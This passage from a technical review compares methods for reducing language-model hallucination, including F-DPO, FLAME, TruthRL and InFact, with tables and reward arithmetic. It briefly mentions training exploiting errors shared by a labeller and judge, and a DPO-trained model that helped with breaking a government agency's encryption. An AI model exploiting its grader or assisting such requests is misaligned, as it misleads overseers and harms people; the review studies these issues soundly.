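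| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |

With a margin of 100, the weight on a true-false pair starts at almost its maximum of 1 and barely falls in practice. It would drop to half only when m reached 100, and by then the odds of the true answer over the false one would have grown by a factor of about 10⁴³ relative to the reference model. A true-false pair therefore has twice the weight of an ordinary pair at the start and eight times the weight by the time both have reached m = 20. Because the weight can't exceed 1, raising an already large margin has almost no effect, which would explain why Chaduvula and colleagues saw similar results with margins between 50 and 100.

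This is risky because Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate when every pair had the same constant weight, and here the weight is nearly constant for 20,000 of the 45,000 training pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues' models did not degenerate in this way, and their helpfulness scores on held-out prompts rose in all seven cases. A low learning rate and the 25,000 ordinary pairs may have prevented degeneration.

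The training pairs came from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 general preferences, together with synthetic pairs in which a language model had slipped two or three errors into a correct answer. This table gives the hallucination rate on held-out prompts, with the two parts of the method tested separately on five of the models:

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | Swapping only | Margin only | F-DPO |
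|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | – | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | – | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more, though Qwen2.5 14B's rate rose by less than one percentage point. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO for every model. It still raised Gemma 2 2B's rate from 9.8% before this training to 11.6%, a smaller increase than ordinary DPO caused.

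The margin did surprisingly well without the swap, considering that the dataset still contained pairs in which the false answer was marked as preferred. This may be because d is −1 in the formula for these pairs, which makes the margin work in reverse. Their weight falls to about 0.00005, so they barely affect training. Much of F-DPO's benefit may therefore come from removing the influence of mislabelled pairs, which a developer could also do by deleting them.

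### When the labeller is also the judge

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked the training answers as factual or hallucinated. It then graded the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and the rates in the table are the share of answers it scored below 5. If GPT-4o-mini consistently mistakes a false claim for a true one, F-DPO trains models to make that claim and the test counts it as correct. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its grades with human annotators' grades on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. This is good agreement, but it doesn't rule out errors shared by the labels and the grades, which training would exploit.

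Some of the grades measure something other than factuality. One prompt asked for help breaking a government agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO went along with the request and scored 1, on the grounds that its answer promoted illegal and unethical actions. The F-DPO model declined and scored 9. Declining may well be the better response, but a refusal contains few factual claims that could be wrong. If the held-out prompts include many like this, part of the fall in "hallucination" comes from more frequent refusals.

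Chaduvula and colleagues also tested the models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the results were much less striking. Most of the models had hallucination rates of only 1% to 4% before F-DPO, and it changed them little. Qwen3 8B, which had improved the most on the held-out Skywork prompts, got worse, from 1.7% to 3.0%. Oddly, before F-DPO, Qwen3 8B hallucinated on 42.4% of the Skywork prompts but only 1.7% of the AlpacaEval ones. The judge also found 49.2% of its Skywork answers unhelpful, so the model was probably failing at something more basic than recalling facts, and F-DPO may have fixed that.

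The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. On this test, ordinary DPO lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 47.2%, and F-DPO raised it to 58.5%. This supports the main finding, although models can score higher on the test merely by favouring denials and hedges.

Using several judges and discarding the pairs on which they disagree can reduce the dependence on any single judge. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) applies this method to one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The researchers used two automatic metrics, one that measures similarity to the source and one that tests whether the source implies the summary. The metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs. After DPO on the rest, the researchers graded the summaries with a third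 metric, AlignScore, which they had not used for labelling. On news articles, the score of BART, an older summarising model with 406 million parameters, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, and that of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 86.1 to 88.7. Discarding the disputed pairs accounted for 8 points of BART's gain, but lowered GPT-J's score on Reddit posts by up to two points.

The two summaries in a pair were often nearly identical, because they were the top two results of the same search. These pairs worked well, although Razin and colleagues had found that DPO can go wrong on nearly identical answers. BART scored 86.6 with them and 72.0 with pairs that shared little wording, presumably because a difference of one detail makes clear what the label refers to.

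Ye and colleagues also tested RLHF on general human preferences, which lowered AlignScore on the Reddit posts for all three models, from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART. As with Llama-2-Chat, both the labels and the algorithm differ, so the drop can't be attributed to PPO alone. However, when ChatGPT judged overall quality, summaries from the models trained for consistency won only 39% to 43% of comparisons against the RLHF summaries. The winning summaries tended to include more detail, while the models trained for consistency had learned to leave out details they might get wrong.

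## DPO with separate rewards for helpfulness and factuality

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model both helpful and accurate by running DPO on two sets of preference pairs together, one labelled for helpfulness and the other for factuality. Comparing the two sets is still useful, even though the models are old, because both came from the same pool of answers.

### When better-informed answers make a model worse

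Lin and colleagues began with a pilot experiment in which accuracy was the only goal. They showed the pretrained Llama 2 7B five example biographies, then had it write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory. It also wrote ten of each with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. On 183 other people, the passages raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4, so the biographies written with them looked like better training material. They turned out to be worse for both SFT and DPO:

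| Training | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | FActScore | Correct claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT | from memory | | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | with passages | | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | from memory, higher FActScore | from memory, lower FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | with passages | from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

DPO on the model's own biographies, as in FactTune, improved accuracy slightly. Training the model to prefer the better-informed biographies lowered the score to 23.5. That model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 37 after SFT on the same kind of text, but fewer of them were correct.

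The likely reason is the one Schulman gave for SFT, that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. If a preferred biography gives an obscure painter's birthplace, taken from a Wikipedia passage, the model learns to give other painters' birthplaces too and has to make them up. DPO probably did more harm than SFT because every rejected biography came from the model's memory, so training also discouraged it from writing what it remembered, including the true parts.

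*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests another mechanism. In its SFT experiments, learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, so it relied more on the surrounding words. When asked for a biography, such a model may write a plausible life story that isn't specific to the person named.

The two kinds of biography could also differ in style, so the pilot doesn't prove that unfamiliar facts caused the whole drop. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) point out in *Style-Debiased DPO* that DPO learns any feature that consistently separates preferred from rejected answers. They first trained a model on new documents, then used DPO to train it to prefer reference answers to its own. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, and ordinary DPO did not improve accuracy.

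One remedy is to swap the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that differ only in style, and to reweight those pairs. If two pairs in five differ in their facts and three only in style, each of the three gets a weight of 2/3. The initial net push towards the reference style is then 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, which leaves the push towards the facts. This version improved accuracy. Pairing a model's own answers with each other avoids much of the problem, since both come from the same model and the same kind of prompt.

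*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) still reports competitive results from DPO on another model's answers. For models that describe images, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) proposes a compromise in which GPT-4V corrects the model's own answers, changing as little as possible. Before DPO begins, SFT on the corrected answers makes the model more likely to produce them.

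### Training for both goals

The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and varied instructions. After SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and some examples of grading, the model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts. Lin and colleagues then had the same model rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one.

For prompts that called for facts, they also measured each answer's factual precision against Wikipedia. The most and least precise answers formed a factuality pair, unless their helpfulness scores differed by more than 0.5. This gave 18,454 helpfulness pairs and 3,315 factuality pairs.

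The table shows accuracy on biographies and the win rate on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions. GPT-4 judged each model against the one trained with DPO for helpfulness alone, so that model's win rate is 50%.

| Starting model | DPO pairs | Win rate | FActScore | Correct claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT | helpfulness | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
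| SFT | factuality | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| SFT | both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Changed SFT | none | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Changed SFT | helpfulness | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Changed SFT (full FLAME) | both | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Helpfulness training added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 errors to the average biography. About 30% of the added claims were correct, compared with 44% of the SFT model's claims. Factuality training reduced errors but also removed some correct claims. It still made the model more helpful than the SFT model, though the gain was much smaller than with helpfulness training. Training on both kinds of pair kept the full gain in helpfulness and returned precision to about the SFT model's level.

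The full method also changes SFT, based on the pilot's results. For the 1,013 SFT prompts that called for facts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answers with ones the pretrained model had written, and they kept the human answers to the other 2,187. This alone raised FActScore from 44.7 to 49.5. Using the model's own answers for every prompt gave 48.5 and made the model slightly less helpful. Kaplan and colleagues found that freezing some of a model's parameters during SFT also reduces hallucination when the model doesn't need to learn new facts.

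Much of FLAME's advantage comes from its changes to SFT. On biographies, the full method scored 5.6 points higher than standard SFT followed by DPO for helpfulness. Changing only the SFT step accounts for 4.0 of those points, and adding the factuality pairs to DPO accounts for the other 1.6. The separate factuality reward mattered more on the AlpacaEval prompts that called for facts, where the factuality pairs added 4.8 points and the changes to SFT added 2.3.

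The pretrained model, given five examples in its prompt, scored 53.1 for biography precision, higher than any of the trained models. But it made only 15.3 correct claims per biography, compared with 25.9 for full FLAME. There was little sign that FLAME had taught the model more facts, as full FLAME scored 69.1 on MMLU, compared with 69.3 for the standard method.

One weakness is the fact-checker that labelled the pairs. When Lin and colleagues used it to rank answers by their number of errors, its ranking correlated only weakly with that of human annotators (0.34). The version of FActScore that graded the final models used a similar small Llama model, so some of the measured improvement may come from mistakes that the two checkers share.

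### Why longer answers contain more errors

After helpfulness training, biographies were 22% longer than after SFT, and answers on AlpacaEval were 64% longer. Longer answers contain more claims, and a larger share of those claims tends to be wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longest biographies had about five times as many claims as the shortest and nearly nine times as many errors.

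An early mistake had little effect on the precision of later text. Zhao and colleagues put a false detail into the first sentence of a biography and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. The length of the preceding text also had little effect. When GPT-4o wrote 200 words about a person's career, precision stayed near 92.5% whether about 100 or 400 words on the person's early life came first.

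The main cause was that the model ran out of facts it knew reliably. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of someone's life with 400 words split between two parts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each answer kept to one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. Other combinations of topics gave similar differences. Once a model has used up what it knows about a person's childhood, it can be more accurate if it moves on to their career than if it keeps writing about their childhood.

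Rewarding detail produces false claims, but longer answers need not contain more errors if the training also penalises errors. On the AlpacaEval prompts that called for facts, answers were 23% longer after FLAME's factuality training than after SFT, while errors fell from 29.0 to 19.0 per answer.

### Deciding which prompts need facts

Lin and colleagues asked the SFT model whether answering each prompt required factual knowledge from Wikipedia, and created factuality pairs only for prompts where it answered yes. This was meant to separate prompts that call for accuracy, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Without this filter, training would favour whichever story about the pig contained the highest share of verifiable claims.

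Removing the filter from the DPO stage raised the biography score from 45.0 to 46.8 but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. In DPO, the filter therefore preserves helpfulness but somewhat reduces accuracy on biographies. Removing it from SFT lowered both the biography score, from 49.5 to 48.4, and the win rate against the original SFT model, from 51.2% to 47.6%. Without the filter, SFT used both human and self-written answers for every prompt, instead of one or the other depending on the prompt.

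Lin and colleagues also tried scoring factuality only on sentences that contain factual knowledge, since an opening such as "Of course" contains nothing to check. They used the model to classify the sentences. The biography score dropped to 42.9, almost as low as with no factuality pairs. They attribute the drop to the classifier's many mistakes. For example, it labeled a sentence about which computer succeeded the Commodore 64 as containing no factual knowledge.

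### One combined score

Lin and colleagues motivated the separate rewards by arguing that a single number tends to under-represent factuality. One of their own experiments complicates that argument. They made a combined score by adding an answer's helpfulness, from 1 to 5, to five times its factual precision, from 0 to 1. They then used the combined score to choose pairs for the prompts that called for facts:

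| How they chose the pairs | Pairs | Win rate | Biography FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least precise answers | 3,315 | 51.7% | 44.9 |
| Every two answers that differed clearly in precision | 5,126 | 50.7% | 45.0 |
| Highest and lowest combined scores | 6,340 | 50.1% | 45.1 |

These results are practically the same. With 805 prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by nearly two points, and each row seems to come from a single training run.

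DPO with separate rewards might behave like DPO with a combined reward because both balance helpfulness against factuality. Suppose answer A scores 4.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for precision, while answer B scores 4.0 and 0.7. Their combined scores are 7.0 and 7.5, so B is preferred in a combined pair. With separate rewards, A would be preferred in a helpfulness pair and B in a factuality pair. If both pairs appeared equally often, the DPO loss would be lowest when the odds between A and B were the same as in the reference model. The balance therefore depends on how often each kind of pair appears, whereas a combined reward sets it with an explicit weight. DPO's implicit reward also gives each answer only one number, however many rewards produced the labels.

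The first version of the paper described the combined score as no clear improvement in factuality and slightly worse for helpfulness. In the NeurIPS version, Lin and colleagues added that a single reward, which PPO could also use, may be able to improve both. That is a reasonable interpretation, but they didn't test it with PPO. The combined score also seems to have replaced only the factuality pairs, while the helpfulness pairs stayed in the training data. The experiment therefore suggests that a combined score can replace a purely factual one, but doesn't show that it would be enough on its own. It does make it more likely that the extra errors came from leaving accuracy out of the helpfulness score than from using a single score.

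### Repeating FLAME

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published an independent reproduction. They retrained the four main models at 70 billion parameters and confirmed only part of the result:

| Model | FActScore, original | FActScore, repeated | Win rate, original | Win rate, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1% | 26.1% |
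| SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Changed SFT | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| Full FLAME | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2% | 37.7% |

The absolute FActScores aren't comparable, because the two teams checked claims in different ways. Amatya and colleagues again found FLAME more accurate than the standard method, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. They did not reproduce the finding that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness. Helpfulness had already fallen after the changed SFT, so the factuality pairs can't be the only cause. Amatya and colleagues had to replace the original reward models, which Lin and colleagues never released, and they left the grading examples out of the changed SFT. Either difference could have lowered the win rate. They also trained each model only once.

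Amatya and colleagues also tried FLAME on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found no significant gain in accuracy. VeriScore precision went from 35.1% to 33.8% on biographies and from 61.8% to 62.1% on fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts. However, this is a poor test of FLAME's central idea. FLAME depends on the model learning from its own answers, but for prompts that called for facts, they reused SFT answers written by Llama 2 70B. They also started from a model that had already been through instruction training, and trained only a small set of added parameters.

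F-DPO, tested on newer models, resembles the two-reward design because it trains on general preferences and factuality labels together. On held-out prompts, Chaduvula and colleagues found that all seven models were more helpful after F-DPO than after ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval, five of the seven stayed within 0.05 points of their helpfulness before training, on a ten-point scale. Helpfulness rose from 7.30 to 7.60 for Llama 3.2 1B and fell from 8.21 to 8.00 for Qwen3 8B. These results suggest that training for accuracy need not reduce helpfulness much, but GPT-4o-mini graded both qualities, and a model that grades an answer as false is likely to grade it as less helpful too.

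In 10,000 of the pairs, both answers contained errors, so these pairs taught only general preference. When Chaduvula and colleagues also removed them, hallucination rose in three of the five models they tested and fell in the other two, so it is unclear whether such pairs help or harm accuracy.

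## Rewarding a model for admitting that it does not know

In a long answer, a model can leave out a fact it isn't sure of. When asked about that fact directly, it must either guess or abstain. The scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions determine whether training reinforces guessing or abstaining.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is. Now let a wrong answer cost c, while abstaining still earns 0. A guess then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when

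p > c / (1 + c)

When *c*, the ratio of the penalty for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one, is 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Kang and colleagues' rewards of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one make *c* 1.5, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 60%, the same threshold as in Schulman's argument. If a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

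Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. Right-or-wrong grading gives it about 64 points for guessing and 60 for abstaining. If each wrong answer also loses a point (c = 1), guessing earns about 28 points, while abstaining still earns 60.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through the later stages of training because of this incentive. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that more tests for hallucination would help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

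They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the same rule solved for c. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) If the question doesn't state the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and whether a bold or a cautious model scores higher may depend on the penalty used.

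Kalai and colleagues did not train models to test the argument. Other researchers have come close to such a test by training models with right-or-wrong scores as the reward.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems. One of these gives the average of a run of consecutive whole numbers after someone has erased one, and asks for the erased number. The starting number is not given, so the problem has many solutions. A model trained this way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

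Refusals fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in one human-written set before PPO and 8% after. Nine of the twelve refusal rates, one for each model on each of three test sets, ended at 2% or less.

Shi, Zhao and Song then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85% of the problems in the same test set, but the smallest model refused only 4% and needed a training mix with 30% unanswerable problems. The 7B model's accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary PPO, and its accuracy on a sample of the harder MATH set stayed at 72%.

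This reward teaches a model to recognise questions that have no answer, which is different from admitting that it does not know an answer. On a solvable problem, a refusal earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was still the better choice. Refusals also rose from 9% to 99% on a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but the answerable questions in the tests were all mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well.

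### Separating abstentions from errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the penalty for errors into the reward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so c is 1. They trained with GRPO, which compares each answer with others sampled for the same question. They also tried a two-valued reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

The difference shows up in the advantages that GRPO computes. These are the values for three possible groups of four answers:

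| Answers in the group | "I don't know", two-valued | Wrong answer, two-valued | "I don't know", three-valued | Wrong answer, three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

With two reward values, an abstention always gets the same advantage as an error. The model learns nothing from the first group, because every answer scores −1. Training makes abstaining less likely whenever a group includes a right answer, as the other two do, and never makes it more likely.

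With three reward values, an abstention always gets a higher advantage than an error, but that advantage is positive only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the same 50% threshold as before, and GRPO applies it without separately estimating what the model knows. The second row of the table is a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' claim that every group containing a right answer discourages abstention.

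They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages to consult, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue ask questions that require combining several facts. These are the averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
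| With documents | none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| With documents | SFT | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% | −17.8 |
| With documents | GRPO, two-valued | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | +4.5 |
| With documents | GRPO, three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | +25.6 |
| From memory | none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| From memory | SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | −50.3 |
| From memory | GRPO, two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | −26.7 |
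| From memory | GRPO, three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | +10.5 |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention, and PPO with a right-or-wrong reward nearly did the same in mathematics. When the model answered from memory, the three-valued reward slightly lowered the share of right answers, so all of the improvement came from abstaining instead of making errors. When the model had documents, the three-valued reward led to 7.8 points fewer right answers than the two-valued reward but 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. This is a better result if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one.

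The model mostly abstained when it made sense to. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. On GSM8K, most of which it could solve, it abstained only 2.7% of the time, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. By contrast, R-Tuning, an SFT method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed before the training, made the model abstain on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems. On MuSiQue with documents, the score for right minus wrong answers rose from −60.5 to −0.9, still no better than the 0 the model would get by always abstaining.

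The reward also depends on a reliable checker. Wei and colleagues used a language model to compare answers with the reference. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model answered almost no CRAG questions correctly, got 3.6% wrong, and abstained on the rest. This was probably because the rule rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which made answering seem riskier than it was.

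### Choosing the threshold

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two at 1 and −1. This table gives the results on CRAG, with two ways of scoring the trained models:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if abstaining is worth 0 | Score if it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
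| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but their main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, averaged over the test questions. This is the same reward used to train that model, so it should score highest. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, as it might be in medicine, the model trained with 0.5 does better. The reward should therefore reflect how harmful errors and abstentions are in the intended use.

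Even a small reward for abstaining can greatly reduce errors. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 10%. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-4B's error rate fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. Its share of right answers, already far below that threshold at 2.7%, fell to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, errors fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, though training had included questions from the same source.

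The models learned to avoid wrong answers faster than they learned to give correct ones. In the first 40 training steps of another model, MiMo-7B, errors on TriviaQA dropped steeply while accuracy barely changed. Most of the gain in accuracy came after the error rate had levelled off. An early fall in hallucination may therefore be weak evidence that a model is getting better at answering.

### The same ordering as preference pairs

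DPO uses preference pairs instead of numerical rewards, but the pairs can express the same ordering, with a right answer preferred to an abstention and an abstention preferred to a wrong answer. How often each kind of pair appears then sets how confident the model must be before it answers instead of abstaining.

Suppose the model is right on 30% of a group of questions and can't tell which ones. A developer samples one answer to each of 100 such questions and pairs it with "I don't know". The answer wins in 30 pairs and the abstention wins in 70. If we treat answering as a single option and count each pair lost by a wrong answer c times, the DPO loss is lowest when

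β × (log-ratio of answering − log-ratio of abstaining) = log( p / (c(1 − p)) )

The right-hand side is positive only when p is above c / (1 + c), the same threshold as before. When p is 30% and c is 1, it is −0.85, so DPO makes the model more likely to abstain than the reference model.

However, these counts describe the model that wrote the sampled answers. If training raises its accuracy on such questions to 60%, new pairs would favour answering by 60 to 40, but the old ones still favour abstaining by 70 to 30. If training instead lowers its accuracy, the old pairs favour abstaining less than new ones would. GRPO avoids this problem by counting again each time it samples a group of answers.

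One of Wei and colleagues' experiments suggests that an outdated estimate of what the model knows can do harm even with GRPO. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the questions that the model got wrong every time. Using a reward of 1 for abstaining on those questions and −1 for any other response to them lowered the average of right minus wrong answers from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the marks went out of date as the model learned.

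They also compared GRPO with DPO and with iterative DPO, which builds new pairs after each round. These are the averages over the four sets, again for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% | −0.1 |
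| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | +12.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% | −2.0 |
| GRPO, three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | +25.6 |

The third round of iterative DPO produced as many right answers as GRPO. GRPO's 13-point lead came entirely from abstaining where the DPO model made errors. The fourth round of DPO undid most of the progress, so anyone using this method would need to test after each round and keep the best model.

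Wei and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead over DPO to online training, but DPO's preference pairs also set a much lower threshold for answering. An abstention was preferred to a wrong answer only on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. On every other question, a right answer was preferred to a wrong one. DPO therefore trained the model to answer even a question it got right once in a hundred attempts, whereas the GRPO reward favours abstaining when the chance of being right is below 50%. This difference could explain much of DPO's reluctance to abstain. A fair comparison would build the pairs with the same threshold as the reward.

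### One reward for PPO and DPO

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, came closer to a fair comparison by using one reward for both algorithms. They assembled 3,000 questions, each with several levels of correct answer, from the most informative (level 1) to the least. The reward is

- 1 / √level for a correct answer
- 0 for abstaining
- −1 for a wrong answer

For example, if the question is where Barack Obama was born, naming the hospital earns a reward of 1, "Honolulu" earns 0.71 and "the United States" earns 0.58. Suppose a model is 60% sure of the hospital, 95% sure of Honolulu and 99% sure of the country. The expected rewards are 0.20, 0.62 and 0.56, so "Honolulu" is the best answer. If the model were 85% sure of the hospital, naming it would have an expected reward of 0.70 and become the best answer. The reward encourages a model to be as specific as its knowledge allows, and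 to abstain if even a vague answer is too risky.

Before using this reward, Cohen and colleagues trained the model with SFT. They taught it to say "I don't know" where its own answer was wrong, and to give a more informative answer where its own was correct but vague. This gave the later stage some abstentions to reinforce, as Schulman had recommended. PPO then maximised the reward directly, while in DPO the reward determined which answer was preferred. Without the SFT stage, a small model trained with DPO was correct on 54.2% of the TriviaQA questions it answered, compared with 63.8% with it.

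They compared the algorithms on Llama 3.2 1B. In this table, precision is the share of answered questions that the model got right, and recall is the share of all questions that it got right:

| Test | Untrained, right | DPO, precision | PPO, precision | DPO, recall | PPO, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.1% | 63.8% | 61.5% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| PopQA | 35.0% | 47.6% | 47.2% | 31.0% | 31.5% |
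| TruthfulQA | 29.5% | 49.8% | 50.1% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Natural Questions | 20.5% | 35.9% | 34.1% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 71.9% | 78.1% | 76.6% | 70.5% | 71.2% |

Both algorithms made the model much more precise, but it gave somewhat fewer right answers. The main difference is that the PPO model answered slightly more often. On TriviaQA, it attempted 70% of the questions and the DPO model 64% (recall divided by precision). Which one did better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. PPO has the higher F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on three of the five tests. If we subtract wrong answers from right ones, DPO scores higher on four of them, by between 0.6 and 3.3 points.

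The results on informativeness were just as close. On GRANOLA QA, which supplied some of the training questions, DPO led by 4.6 points in accuracy, but PPO led by half a point on the measure that gives credit for specific answers.

Cohen and colleagues judged the gap too small to be statistically significant and, to save resources, used only DPO for the larger models. But they report no significance test or repeated runs, so either algorithm could still be a few points better. The comparison also used only one model, with 1 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about larger models that know more and may be better at judging what they know. Because both algorithms started from a model that SFT had already taught to abstain, the comparison doesn't show which would be better at teaching abstention from scratch.

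The experiment shows that DPO can work well with a reward of this kind. The 1-billion-parameter model abstained on 36% of TriviaQA questions after DPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, DPO raised precision on TriviaQA from 53.5% to 70.1%, but recall fell to 47.2%. These results make it more likely that the choice of pairs limited DPO's performance in Wei and colleagues' comparison, although their model had not gone through the same SFT stage.

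### What the leading laboratories report

Laboratories now publish some figures on abstention in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in 41 subjects. The model answers from memory. A right answer counts as +1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0, which is the rule with c = 1.

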